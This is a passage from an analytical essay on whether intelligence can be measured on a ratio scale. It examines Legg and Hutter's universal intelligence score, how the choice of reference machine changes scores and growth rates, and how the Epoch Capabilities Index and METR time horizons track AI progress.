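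Averaging also supports Hutter's preference for the raw scale in his chess example, where an extra 0.001 makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent. Whatever the program's level, the extra 0.001 is equivalent to one more chance in a thousand of playing perfectly instead of scoring zero. Hutter adds that a perfect player, at 1, is only 1,000 times more intelligent than a program at 0.001, not infinitely more. This claim about ratios fits poorly with his claim that an extra 0.001 is a tiny gain, because if ratios count, a program that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has doubled its intelligence. Hutter admits that these arguments are not easy to make rigorous.

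### Where to put zero

Averaging leaves the zero open. The table measures the learner and the strong agent from three different zeros.

| Zero | Learner | Strong agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 0, which no agent has | 0.60 | 0.825 | 1.4 |
| The worst possible agent (0.125) | 0.475 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| The random agent (0.40) | 0.20 | 0.425 | 2.1 |

Two people may therefore agree about everything both agents do, even if one says the strong agent is more than twice as intelligent as the learner and the other says it is only 40% more intelligent.

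Under the symmetric weighting that Leike and Hutter mention, the random agent scores exactly 1/2, and every agent scores below 1. If ratios of raw scores, measured from the original zero, were ratios of intelligence, even AIXI would be less than twice as intelligent as the random agent. It is more plausible that ratios of raw scores are not ratios of intelligence.

Part of the reason is that Υ includes rewards that agents get whatever they do. In the toy example, the environment that always pays 1 adds 0.125 to every score. Without it, the learner would score 0.475 and the strong agent 0.70, so the ratio of their scores would rise from 1.4 to 1.5 although neither agent's abilities had changed.

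Mass doesn't have this problem, because an empty pan adds nothing to what is already on the balance. To find a zero for intelligence in the same way, we would need to combine agents so that their intelligence adds up. Tossing a coin to choose between two agents can't do this, because the average never exceeds the better of their scores. Putting agents in a team might not do it either. Hutter notes that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects, but he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

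### Scores with punishments

A more natural zero is the score of an agent that ignores rewards. Alexander and Hutter's *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* defines a symmetric version of Υ in which that score is exactly zero. To see how rewards and punishments cancel, suppose three agents each try two equally simple environments. In the first, the left button gives a reward of 0.8 and the right button gives 0.2. In the second, each button gives a punishment of the same size instead.

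| Agent | Paying environment | Charging environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Finds the better button at once | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The agent that always presses left happens to do well in one environment and equally badly in the other, so its average is zero. Only an agent that responds to the rewards averages more than zero. Rewards that don't depend on which button the agent presses also cancel. If both buttons gave 0.1 more reward in one environment and 0.1 less in the other, all three averages would stay the same.

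Alexander and Hutter give each environment and its reverse the same weight by starting every program with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed. Each program then has a counterpart of equal length with the opposite rewards. They argue that this removes a bias, because using negative numbers for rewards and positive numbers for punishments would be just as valid as our convention.

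The paper also argues informally that an agent and its mirror image should have opposite scores, and Alexander, Quarel and colleagues later made a version of this argument rigorous. In their version, a combined agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act as the original agent or as its mirror image. Swapping rewards and punishments only swaps heads and tails, so the combined agent's behavior doesn't change. Its score is the average of the two agents' scores. If every agent whose behavior is unchanged by the swap scores zero, that average is zero, so the two scores must be opposite.

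Together with averaging, this symmetry is enough for a ratio scale in Suppes's sense. Averaging allows us to change only the unit and the zero, and the symmetry fixes the zero. We can then meaningfully say that one agent scores twice as much as another. Growth rates are also meaningful for agents with scores above zero, but not for an agent whose score rises from −0.1 to 0.1.

It is less clear that zero on this scale means no intelligence. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act as AIXI or as AIXI's mirror image scores zero, the same as one that always presses left, but it pursues either reward or punishment with the greatest possible skill. Alexander and Hutter compare a negative score to getting every question wrong in a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They therefore consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure,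 which reflects how consistently an agent reaches extreme totals in either direction. AIXI and its mirror image have the same absolute score, but a fair toss between them still scores zero, so this measure breaks the averaging rule. The argument for a ratio scale works only if intelligence means success at getting rewards.

Legg and Joel Veness set the zero of their practical test in a similar way. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they estimate an agent's score by using random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as environments. Rewards range from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determines whether their signs are reversed. The test runs every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

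Legg and Veness tried the test on several learning programs, using 10,000 samples for most of them. In trials of 100,000 steps, the programs ranked as they expected, with the random agent last, simple learners above it, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, first. In shorter trials the learning programs scored lower because they had less time to learn, and MC-AIXI no longer came first. The random agent's expected score is zero at any trial length.

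Such a test also gives a ratio scale for performance. If one program scores 20 and another 10, the first earns twice as much above chance, on average, in trials of that length. But a slow learner may have a tenth of a fast learner's score after a thousand steps and overtake it after a hundred thousand. To treat either ratio as the ratio of their intelligence, we would need a reason to prefer that trial length. Υ doesn't set one length for all environments, but each environment determines how much reward comes early and how much comes late, so weighting the environments has a similar effect to choosing a length, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

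### Equal rewards and equal amounts of intelligence

Even with an agreed zero, equal steps in expected reward may not be equal steps in intelligence. Early thermometers had a similar problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water but differ by several degrees halfway between, because the liquids expand differently. The length of a mercury column is on a ratio scale, but equal steps in length need not be equal steps in temperature. Physicists eventually settled the question with a theory of heat. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much intelligence corresponds to a given gain in reward.

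In the toy example, raising the reward in the easy task from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.05 to the score, and so does raising the reward in the hard task from 0.8 to 1.0. The first gain might come from dropping a bad habit, while the second might require a new way of planning. Both raise Υ by the same amount because they add the same weighted reward.

The gap between two agents' scores also depends on how an environment rewards success. Suppose three agents take a ten-question quiz and answer 5, 9 and 10 questions correctly.

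| Payment | 5 correct | 9 correct | 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per correct answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 for a perfect result, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

If the environment gives a fixed reward for each correct answer, going from 5 to 9 correct answers adds four times as much reward as going from 9 to 10. If the reward is based on the average instead, the last answer adds more than twice as much as the four before it combined. Υ weights both kinds of quiz by the length of their programs, which has no obvious connection with how much intelligence each answer takes.

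Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to get rewards, so a defender of Υ can answer that there is no further quantity for the score to mismeasure. This definition makes differences in the score meaningful by stipulation, but it also makes the coin-tossing agent that scores 0.6125 slightly more intelligent than the learner. An employer who tosses a coin to choose between a genius and a fool will get one or the other, not a moderately intelligent employee. The average of the two describes only her prospects before the toss.

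The stipulation also does little to help the argument for an explosion, which depends on how a gain in intelligence affects the next generation. Chalmers points out that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. If the two would score almost the same on Υ, then a small increase in the score could bring a very large increase in the ability to build successors, while a larger increase elsewhere on the scale might bring none.

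## How the choice of reference machine changes the range and the growth rate

Someone who accepts reward as the measure of intelligence still has to choose a reference machine. Legg and Hutter did not specify one, although every weight in the score depends on it. Changing the machine can turn slowing growth in the score into accelerating growth for the same agents.

### Why program length is fixed only up to a constant

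A task that takes three lines in one programming language may take thirty in another. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it is first given a translator, a fixed program that interprets the other machine's code. If a translator for machine A's programs takes 100 bits on machine B, then B needs at most 100 bits more than A to describe any environment. Since A can also be given a translator for B's programs, the lengths of the two machines' shortest programs for the same environment never differ by more than the length of the longer translator. This is called the invariance theorem.

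For many purposes the constant is harmless. A disagreement of 100 bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits. Leike and Hutter point out that if we use such weights to predict a sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. But the environments with the most weight in Υ have short programs, and 100 bits may be longer than the whole program.

Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a difference of c bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^c, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a limit of 4^c because it also rescales the weights to add up to exactly one, which can contribute another factor of 2^c.

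Without that rescaling, changing the machine can also change an agent's score by a factor of at most 2^c. If the score could grow forever, this would hardly affect its long-run growth rate. For example, if a score doubled every year for a thousand years on one machine, and the score on another machine was always within a factor of 1,024 of it, the second score would still grow by at least 980 doublings. But an agent whose score is a thousandth of the ceiling has only about ten doublings left, and the choice of machine could account for all of them.

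### The toy example on another machine

In the toy example, the shortest program is the bit string 0 for the easy task and 10 for the hard one. Suppose a second machine swaps these two programs and leaves the others alone. Each task's program length changes by only one bit, but the easy task now has a weight of 1/4 and the hard task 1/2.

| Agent | Score on first machine | Growth factor | Score on second machine | Growth factor |
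|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | | 0.30 | |
| Learner | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Strong | 0.825 | 1.4 | 0.775 | 1.9 |

If these agents were three successive generations, a forecaster using the first machine would report slowing growth, and one using the second would report accelerating growth. Neither would have made a mistake. With weights of about 0.44 for the easy task and 0.31 for the hard one, each step would be a gain of 47%, and the growth would look exponential.

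Differences in score also depend on the reference machine. The gap between the learner and the strong agent is about as large as the gap between the random agent and the learner on the first machine, but almost four times as large on the second. Averaging scores over coin tosses gives an interval scale on each machine, but the two scales are different.

The three agents stay in the same order because each does at least as well as the one before it in all four environments. A specialist that earned 0.2 in the easy task and 0.9 in the hard one would score 0.45 on the first machine and 0.625 on the second. Replacing the specialist with the learner would raise the score by a third on the first machine and lower it by more than a third on the second.

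When the score covers all computable environments, some choice of weights can reverse the order of almost any two agents. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads two agents to a situation where they act differently, then gives one of them full reward forever and the other nothing. If that environment has nearly all the weight, the agent it rewards ranks higher.

### What extreme machines can do

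Leike and Hutter can give one environment so much weight because of a lemma. The weights remain valid if we shrink them all to a total of 0.1% and give the other 99.9% to any environment we like. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a machine that does something similar for a string of a million random bits. Given the one-bit program 0, it prints the string. If a program starts with 1, the machine ignores that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The machine is still universal, but the string's probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than 1/2.

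The lemma explains how Leike and Hutter could keep every deterministic agent's score out of the range from 0.001 to 0.999, by letting the first action determine almost the entire score. On such a machine, successive agents might improve for decades with almost no change in score, then jump nearly to the maximum when one action changed. Genewein and colleagues suggest that Υ is a continuous score that can in principle rise with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. Here, more of either would make almost no difference to the score unless it changed the first action. Agents that randomize their actions can score in that range, but growth in their scores may mean very little, since raising the probability of the better first action from 1% to 2% to 4% would roughly double the score each time.

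The same method can give AIXI a score near zero. For an AIXI built on one machine, we can choose a second machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. On the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while the ceiling is at least 0.999. This works for any deterministic agent, so we can always choose a machine on which a given agent's score has about ten doublings left, or as many more as we like.

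A different construction, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, removes the room for growth. A prior is the set of weights that AIXI uses as its initial beliefs. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If the prior gives this environment 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, the odds stay at 100 to 1 for as long as AIXI follows the policy, because both predict the same observations. The expected reward for departing is then less than 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

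Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can thus be rated almost the most intelligent, because the dogmatic machine lowers the maximum score. An agent that originally scored 0.60 would score about 0.30 on this machine, and the maximum would be only slightly higher. Its successors could then barely improve on its score, however capable they became.

The policy can also be a program that imitates a version of AIXI that minimises reward. An AIXI built on the resulting dogmatic machine would follow that policy for long enough to score near the bottom of the range on the original machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of how a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

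These results also affect scores rescaled as 1/gap, where the gap is the distance between a program's score and the ceiling. With a discount factor of 0.95, a program that has memorised AIXI's first k actions for every possible history scores within 0.95^k of the ceiling, so memorising 135 actions brings it within 0.001. If each year's program memorised 14 more actions than the last, the guaranteed minimum of 1/gap would double every year, although the programs would differ only in the size of their tables. With just two possible observations per step, each table would have to be about 16,000 times as large as the last. The growth would be unlimited only on the reference machine used to define AIXI. On a machine where AIXI scores poorly, the programs would approach AIXI's low score, and 1/gap would level off.

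For agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter can choose a reference machine that makes the lowest and highest possible scores equal. Every program on this machine starts with a key of m bits, and each bit determines whether to swap the agent's two possible actions at the corresponding step. All keys have equal weight, so the two actions have the same average effect. Every agent therefore gets the same score, and no growth is possible.

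Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes from results like these that the score is "entirely subjective". That is right if every universal machine is equally acceptable. A defender of Υ can reply that the machines used in these results are obviously contrived, but then needs a rule that excludes them.

### Simple machines and short translators

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured, for example, by its number of states and symbols. They expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

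The toy example partly supports them. Swapping the weights lowers the strong agent's score by only 6%, but the learner's by a third. A change of weights has less effect on the score of an agent that does well in almost every environment. Yet the strong agent's gap to the ceiling doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10, so 1/gap halves. A growth rate also compares the latest agent with earlier, weaker ones, whose scores depend more on the reference machine.

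A simple reference machine should also exclude many of the extreme cases. On such a machine, an environment that rewards pressing left first would have about the same weight as one that rewards pressing right first, so their effects would roughly cancel. A dogmatic environment must include a program for its favoured policy, so it would have very little weight if that policy were complicated. But a simple policy, such as always pressing the same button, would add few bits.

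One can make the idea precise by requiring short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate the translators' lengths for their bad machines. If disobedience earns less than 0.001 on the dogmatic machine, that machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction must include the favoured policy, so it is long only if the policy is complicated. The machine that gives every agent the same score needs m extra bits to run standard programs when the lifetime is m steps, so a limit of 100 bits would exclude it for lifetimes longer than 100 steps.

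Requiring short translators therefore excludes some bad machines but not all. Even a limit of 10 bits allows weights to differ by a factor of 1,024. Leike and Hutter also point out that the rule only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. His contrived machine can run ordinary programs with one extra bit, but an ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, a coin toss supplies one bit of input, after which the current machine behaves like another one. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies could serve as natural weights.

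Müller proved that the walk from machine to machine has no stable frequencies over the set of all machines. The walk can follow an endless series of machines and never return, because each machine leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches one. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself. The walk has stable frequencies on some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

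Müller also concludes, more generally, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. We can relabel the outputs of every machine in a set, and the new set is as good as the old one but favours different strings. Physicists describing a gas face the same choice, since they can list either the positions or the velocities of its particles first. Müller's proof covers only his own method, but the relabelling argument makes it hard to see how a purely mathematical criterion could single out one machine.

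Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice of machine, because we would have to choose a weight for each one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that for sequence prediction, any such average gives the same predictions as some single universal machine. Young also shows that with enough data, the average prediction error approaches the best possible, whatever the initial weights. This result doesn't help a dogmatic AIXI, which never takes the actions that would give it the data it needs.

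*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes agreeing on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and use interpreters. If researchers all reported Υ on that machine, they could compare their results, as they can compare heights measured from sea level. But the machine, like sea level, would be a convention, so agreeing on it would not show that growth in Υ was growth in intelligence.

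A stricter approach is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this rule to a theory that assigns probabilities to observations, and counts a result as a prediction only if it doesn't depend on the choice of machine. The argument from the ceiling meets this standard, because no universal machine allows a score above one, so sustained exponential growth in Υ is impossible on all of them. A claim that the learner's successor is 40% more intelligent fails, because the figure changes with the machine.

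Some results about agents also pass the test. Leike's thesis proves one for Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The agent then explores enough that its expected future reward eventually approaches that of the best policy, whatever its initial weights. But the result doesn't establish how soon this happens, and an agent that explores may fall into a trap where even the best policy earns little. The result therefore gives no growth rate for Υ, which also depends on the reward lost along the way.

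### Language models as reference machines

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes using language models as reference machines, so that what counts as simple depends on human language and culture. In the test, AI models continue sequences. A program is a hint in ordinary words, such as "chemical elements", and takes fewer bits if the reference model assigns those words a higher probability. The difficulty of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest hint found that lets the reference model continue it correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. Difficulty has no upper limit, and Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale.

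The paper rates twelve AI models with each of three reference models. For two of the twelve, the table shows the difficulty at which the fitted curve falls to two-thirds of puzzles solved.

| Reference model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6-sol | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88 bits | 194 bits | 106 bits | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69 bits | 129 bits | 60 bits | 1.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 59 bits | 125 bits | 66 bits | 2.1 |

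The ratios agree fairly well, which is encouraging for the idea that sensible machines give similar results, but the differences do not agree. Each extra bit doubles the effort needed to search for a solution, so the disagreement between 106 and 60 bits is a factor of about 70 trillion in effort. The order can also change, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is one bit ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the first reference model, ten bits behind with the second and twelve ahead with the third.

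Some of this may be due to chance, because each reference model produced its own set of only 32 to 51 usable puzzles. The 194-bit figure is also an extrapolation, since the hardest puzzle in that set has 190 bits. Still, the results show that the dependence on the machine remains after the ceiling is removed.

### Treating the agent as part of its environment

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) blames the problem on computational dualism, the idea of an agent as pure software. Bennett named it after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. What software does depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about the intelligence of the software alone is subjective.

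Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment and starts from the possible states of the world. A task specifies which outcomes are correct in each situation, and a policy is a constraint on outcomes. Among policies that fit the examples so far, Bennett prefers the "weakest", the one that allows the most outcomes, over the one with the shortest description. Suppose someone learns to cross the road at lights that all happen to have blue poles. "Wait for green" and "wait for green and cross only at blue poles" both fit, but the first is weaker and more likely to work elsewhere. The number of outcomes a policy allows doesn't depend on how many bits are needed to write the policy down.

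This gives an upper bound that Bennett considers objective. For a given task, the most intelligent choice is the weakest correct policy, expressed in whichever vocabulary allows the weakest policies. A vocabulary here is the set of facts about the world that a physical system can represent. No real system can reach the bound, because its vocabulary must be finite. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than many theorists expect.

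The bound doesn't use program lengths, but it still requires weights on tasks. The argument that weak policies work best assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which Bennett defends by saying that the environment doesn't favor any goal. But what counts as one task depends on how finely we divide the world into states and facts, and a different division would give different weights. The bound also applies to one task at a time and doesn't combine an agent's results into a single score. If the bound holds, it supports the view that intelligence has a limit, but it doesn't give a growth rate for machines approaching it.

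## How AI progress is measured when test scores have a ceiling

No one can calculate Υ for a real AI system, so researchers track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a system scores between 0% and 100%. Like Υ, these scores have a ceiling. According to *Interpreting ECI*, by the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they can't show further progress. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into an index with no upper limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. For much the same models, the index has risen in a nearly straight line while METR's measure has grown exponentially.

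### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how fast the score rises from there. The formula comes from item response theory, which was originally a way to compare students who had taken different exams.

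To get a model's capability from its score, we invert the logistic curve, which gives α(C − D) as the natural logarithm of the odds, score/(1 − score). When the slope α is 1, a model that scores 27% has a capability C one unit below the benchmark's difficulty D, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, a gap of three units. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes a 2.3-unit increase in capability, the same as going from 50% to 91%.

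Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 points on the index. The table shows what different scores on each would imply about a model's capability.

| Score | Logarithm of the odds | ECI points from the difficulty, WeirdML | ECI points from the difficulty, ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1.0 | −12 | −5 |
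| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | +25 | +9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | +57 | +22 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | +86 | +33 |

A perfect score would put a model infinitely far above the benchmark. Epoch AI avoids this by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Harder benchmarks extend the scale upwards, as long as some models take both the old tests and the new ones. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and one model scores 95% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Its ability is then 2.9 units above the old test's difficulty and 0.8 below the new one's, so the new test is about 3.8 units harder. A second model scores 70% on the new test, which puts it 1.7 units above the first. On the old test, the two would score about 95% and 99%, and a few unlucky answers could hide the difference. Harder environments can't extend Υ in this way, because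 its sum already includes every computable environment.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale's zero and unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Because this is an interval scale, the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a percentage growth rate in the index would be meaningless.

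Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest score, 169, in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. The top score rose 20 points in the fourteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 24 points in the next fifteen. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024.

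### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which measures a model's ability in a more familiar unit, time. It is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The researchers timed people on a range of mostly software tasks, then ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

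Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, meaning it completes half of the tasks of that length, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 30 minutes. So a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can be relied on to do two hours of work unsupervised.

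Time horizons are measured in hours, so they have a true zero and can double any number of times. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which METR (2026) confirmed when it revised its task suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figures: a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

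When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still held, the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2 would amount to nearly nine doublings, or a horizon about 450 times as long. METR's current doubling time would correspond to about 17 points a year, close to the 19 a year that the leading models have gained since GPT-5. The two measures are therefore fairly consistent, although the index rises roughly linearly while the horizon grows exponentially.

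### One picture with two axes

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither measures AI capability itself. METR's curve has the same form as Epoch AI's:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is a slope. The logarithm of h replaces capability, C, and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. Linear growth in C therefore corresponds to exponential growth in h.

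Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon also rises almost linearly with a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon is associated with an increase of about six percentage points in that share. Steady gains on an ordinary test with a ceiling therefore produce an exponential horizon, at least until a model completes all the tasks. At that rate, a model that completes 70% of them has room for only about five more doublings.

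The exponential trend may also have more to do with how long people take on tasks than with AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who has memorised the multiplication table answers much faster than a child who has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer in a tiny fraction of that time. Few people would conclude that their mathematical abilities differ by as large a factor as their times. If human times behave like this, even steady improvement in an AI model will make its time horizon grow exponentially.

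Taking the horizon as a direct measure of capability also implies, oddly, that the minor update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since on the 80% horizon the gain was only about 40% as large as all previous progress. A defender can also reply that exponential growth always looks like this, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together, but would then be accepting the odd consequence rather than explaining it away.

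Lewis also rejects the straight line as the right picture, because the index gets its intervals from the logistic curve. Scores of 27% and 88% are three units apart because Epoch AI chose that curve, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. He concedes that swapping one common curve for another makes little difference to the broad trend. The bigger assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine C only up to a monotone rescaling, so they give the order of the models but no growth rate.

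Epoch AI connects the bend in 2024, and a 40% speedup in the growth of METR's horizon that October, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. These reward what the new models were best at and separate models of similar ability more sharply than the older benchmarks did. METR's suite also changes task type, from very short software tasks to longer ones made up of many steps. Both measures may have bent because the tests changed, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence of faster progress. Lewis calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive.

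### How well each measure stands up

The best defence of the index is that its main assumption can be tested. Epoch AI plots each benchmark's curve over the actual scores, so anyone can see where it fits badly. If many benchmarks of different difficulty share one curve shape, stretching part of the scale would worsen the fit of the benchmarks located there, so the intervals are more than a convention. But the evidence is thin. Lewis counts around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

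Even a perfect fit would show only that the index measures success on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities and says it uses one mainly for simplicity. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Which model is ahead depends on the mix of benchmarks, much as the ranking of two agents by Υ can depend on the weights. Hong (2026) gave the two highest-scoring models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

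METR's measure can be defended differently, because twice as much human work is a meaningful quantity even if it isn't twice as much intelligence. Its growth rate can also be accurate despite large errors in the horizons. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling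 time.

A robust doubling time doesn't make every doubling an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to drop METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In Fithian's estimates, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon of a model improving at a steady pace would grow quickly over the first range and then appear to slow down. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship is close to a straight line, so METR's assumption fits better for the leading models, which now have horizons of many hours.

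A measure in hours is also limited by the ceiling of the tests behind it. If a model completes nearly every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described its task suite as nearly saturated in March 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Within that interval, the horizon could have barely changed since Opus 4.5 or grown more than thirteenfold. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. METR has since added harder tasks, but its scale, like Epoch AI's, avoids a ceiling only as long as someone keeps writing new tests.

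### Compute and pretraining loss

Measuring AI's inputs instead of its performance can avoid the ceiling. Genewein and colleagues place AI on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in universal AI, the theoretical optimum that AIXI represents. Two of them, Legg and Hutter, devised Υ, but the growth rate the group gives is for effective compute, which at about tenfold a year would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. The group defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This definition requires ranking systems by capability, but not measuring how many times more capable one is than another.

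They leave open whether this will bring linear or exponential growth in capabilities, and they recommend extrapolating with the method of Ho and colleagues. But that method produces the scale of Epoch AI's index, on which recent progress looks roughly linear, while the same progress looks exponential when measured in hours. Someone has to choose a scale before more data can settle which description is right. If capability means Υ, neither linear nor exponential growth can continue to the end of the continuum.

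Pretraining loss measures a model's output and has a floor instead of a ceiling. It is the model's average error in predicting each next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. It can't fall below zero, and in practice its floor is higher because no one can predict text perfectly. OpenAI published its base models' losses on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published the same month, to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

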